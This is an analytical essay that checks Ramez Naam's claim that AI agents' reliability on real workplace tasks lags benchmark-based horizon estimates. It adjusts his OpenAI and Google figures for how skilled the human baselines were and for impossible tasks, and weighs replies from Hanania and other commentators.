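The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that agents' performance on real-world tasks is falling further behind benchmark-based estimates. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google, which published data for only one period. Benchmark-based estimates of this 80% horizon are 33 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google. Naam argues that the gap is growing because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose far more slowly from June to October than forecasts implied.

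Naam makes one claim about the level of agents' performance and another about how fast it improves, and the first is easier to check. Multiplying his figures gives benchmark horizons of about 8.8 hours for OpenAI and 6.2 hours for Google. Naam derived these from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, rather than from direct measurements. He used a rule of thumb that each five-point increase in the index corresponds to a doubling of METR's 80% horizon. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart he reproduces is 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026.

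Much of the remaining gap may arise because the estimates are based on different people. METR's times are for skilled people who are new to the project, and Naam accepts that an expert in the field could be up to ten times as fast. If the companies' estimates assume a researcher who knows the project well, a tenfold correction reduces his gaps from 33 and 41 times to about 3.3 and 4.1 times. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, gaps of that size amount to a delay of six or seven months. METR found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, and correcting by that range instead would give gaps of about 2 to 8 times. So real work does seem harder for agents than benchmark tasks of the same length, but by far less than the uncorrected gaps suggest.

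His claim about the rate depends on OpenAI alone, since one period at Google can't show a trend. The success rates for the two lengths of task allow a rough check. Drawing METR's type of curve through them separately for March and October, with each group of tasks at the middle of its range, gives these horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 min | 133 min | 2.6 times | 5 months |
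| 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min | 1.3 times | 19 months |

OpenAI's internal version of the capabilities index has been rising by 16.4 points a year, according to TechRadar. By Naam's rule of thumb, that is one doubling every 3.7 months, or nearly fourfold growth between March and October. Agents' growth on real tasks fell a little short of that at 50% success but far short at 80%, and the 80% result supports Naam.

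The 50% and 80% horizons grew at such different rates because success rose proportionally more on longer tasks, which flattened the curve of success against task length. On a flatter curve, the 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon. Benchmarks haven't shown this pattern. On METR's 2025 tasks, the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207. If reliability is improving more slowly in the workplace, progress will be slowest on work that gives an agent only one attempt.

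But the 80% figure is very sensitive to small changes in the data. Both groups of tasks are far longer than 15 minutes, so the calculation extends the curve to much shorter tasks than those measured. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 28 minutes, with a doubling time of about six months. That difference could come from the mix of tasks that researchers happened to delegate.

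Unclear requests shorten an agent's 80% horizon more than its 50% horizon. Some workplace tasks are impossible as written because the instructions are ambiguous or a tool is broken. If one task in ten is impossible, an agent has to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. With a slope of 0.6, this more than halves its 80% horizon but reduces its 50% horizon by less than a quarter. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for such tasks.

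A change in the share of impossible tasks would distort the trend. If that share rose from 5% to 10% as researchers delegated more freely, the increase alone would cancel about two and a half months of progress in the 80% horizon. Naam's comparison covers only the four months from June to October, so a shift of that size would hide more than half of the expected growth.

He also compares OpenAI's progress with two extrapolations, one of them from the original *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in 2025. Agents could easily improve more slowly on real work than that scenario predicts and still improve as fast as they do on benchmarks.

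The commentator Richard Hanania discusses Naam's chart in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, but he also quotes a critic who writes as Mouthy Infidel. The critic points out that METR's horizons, the ECI and RE-Bench have all grown exponentially, and infers that very capable AI is close. The agreement between the three measures is weaker evidence than it seems, because RE-Bench is part of METR's suite. All three also rely on benchmark tasks, so they can't be used to answer an objection about work that benchmarks leave out.

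A better reply to Naam is that agents' usefulness may be growing faster than their unaided success. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. The researchers work for the company that makes the model, and people have misjudged how much AI helps them before. Still, agents are only dependable for a quarter of an hour, so this nearly unanimous preference is hard to explain unless researchers have become good at dividing up their work and correcting mistakes.

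Naam himself reports that METR estimates Anthropic's internal capability index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, and judges that AI-assisted research probably accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. These results are some evidence that agents are not stagnating on real research. But the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam also cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. Anthropic's models, staff and computing budget all grew over the same months, so it is hard to say how much of the faster progress its agents caused.
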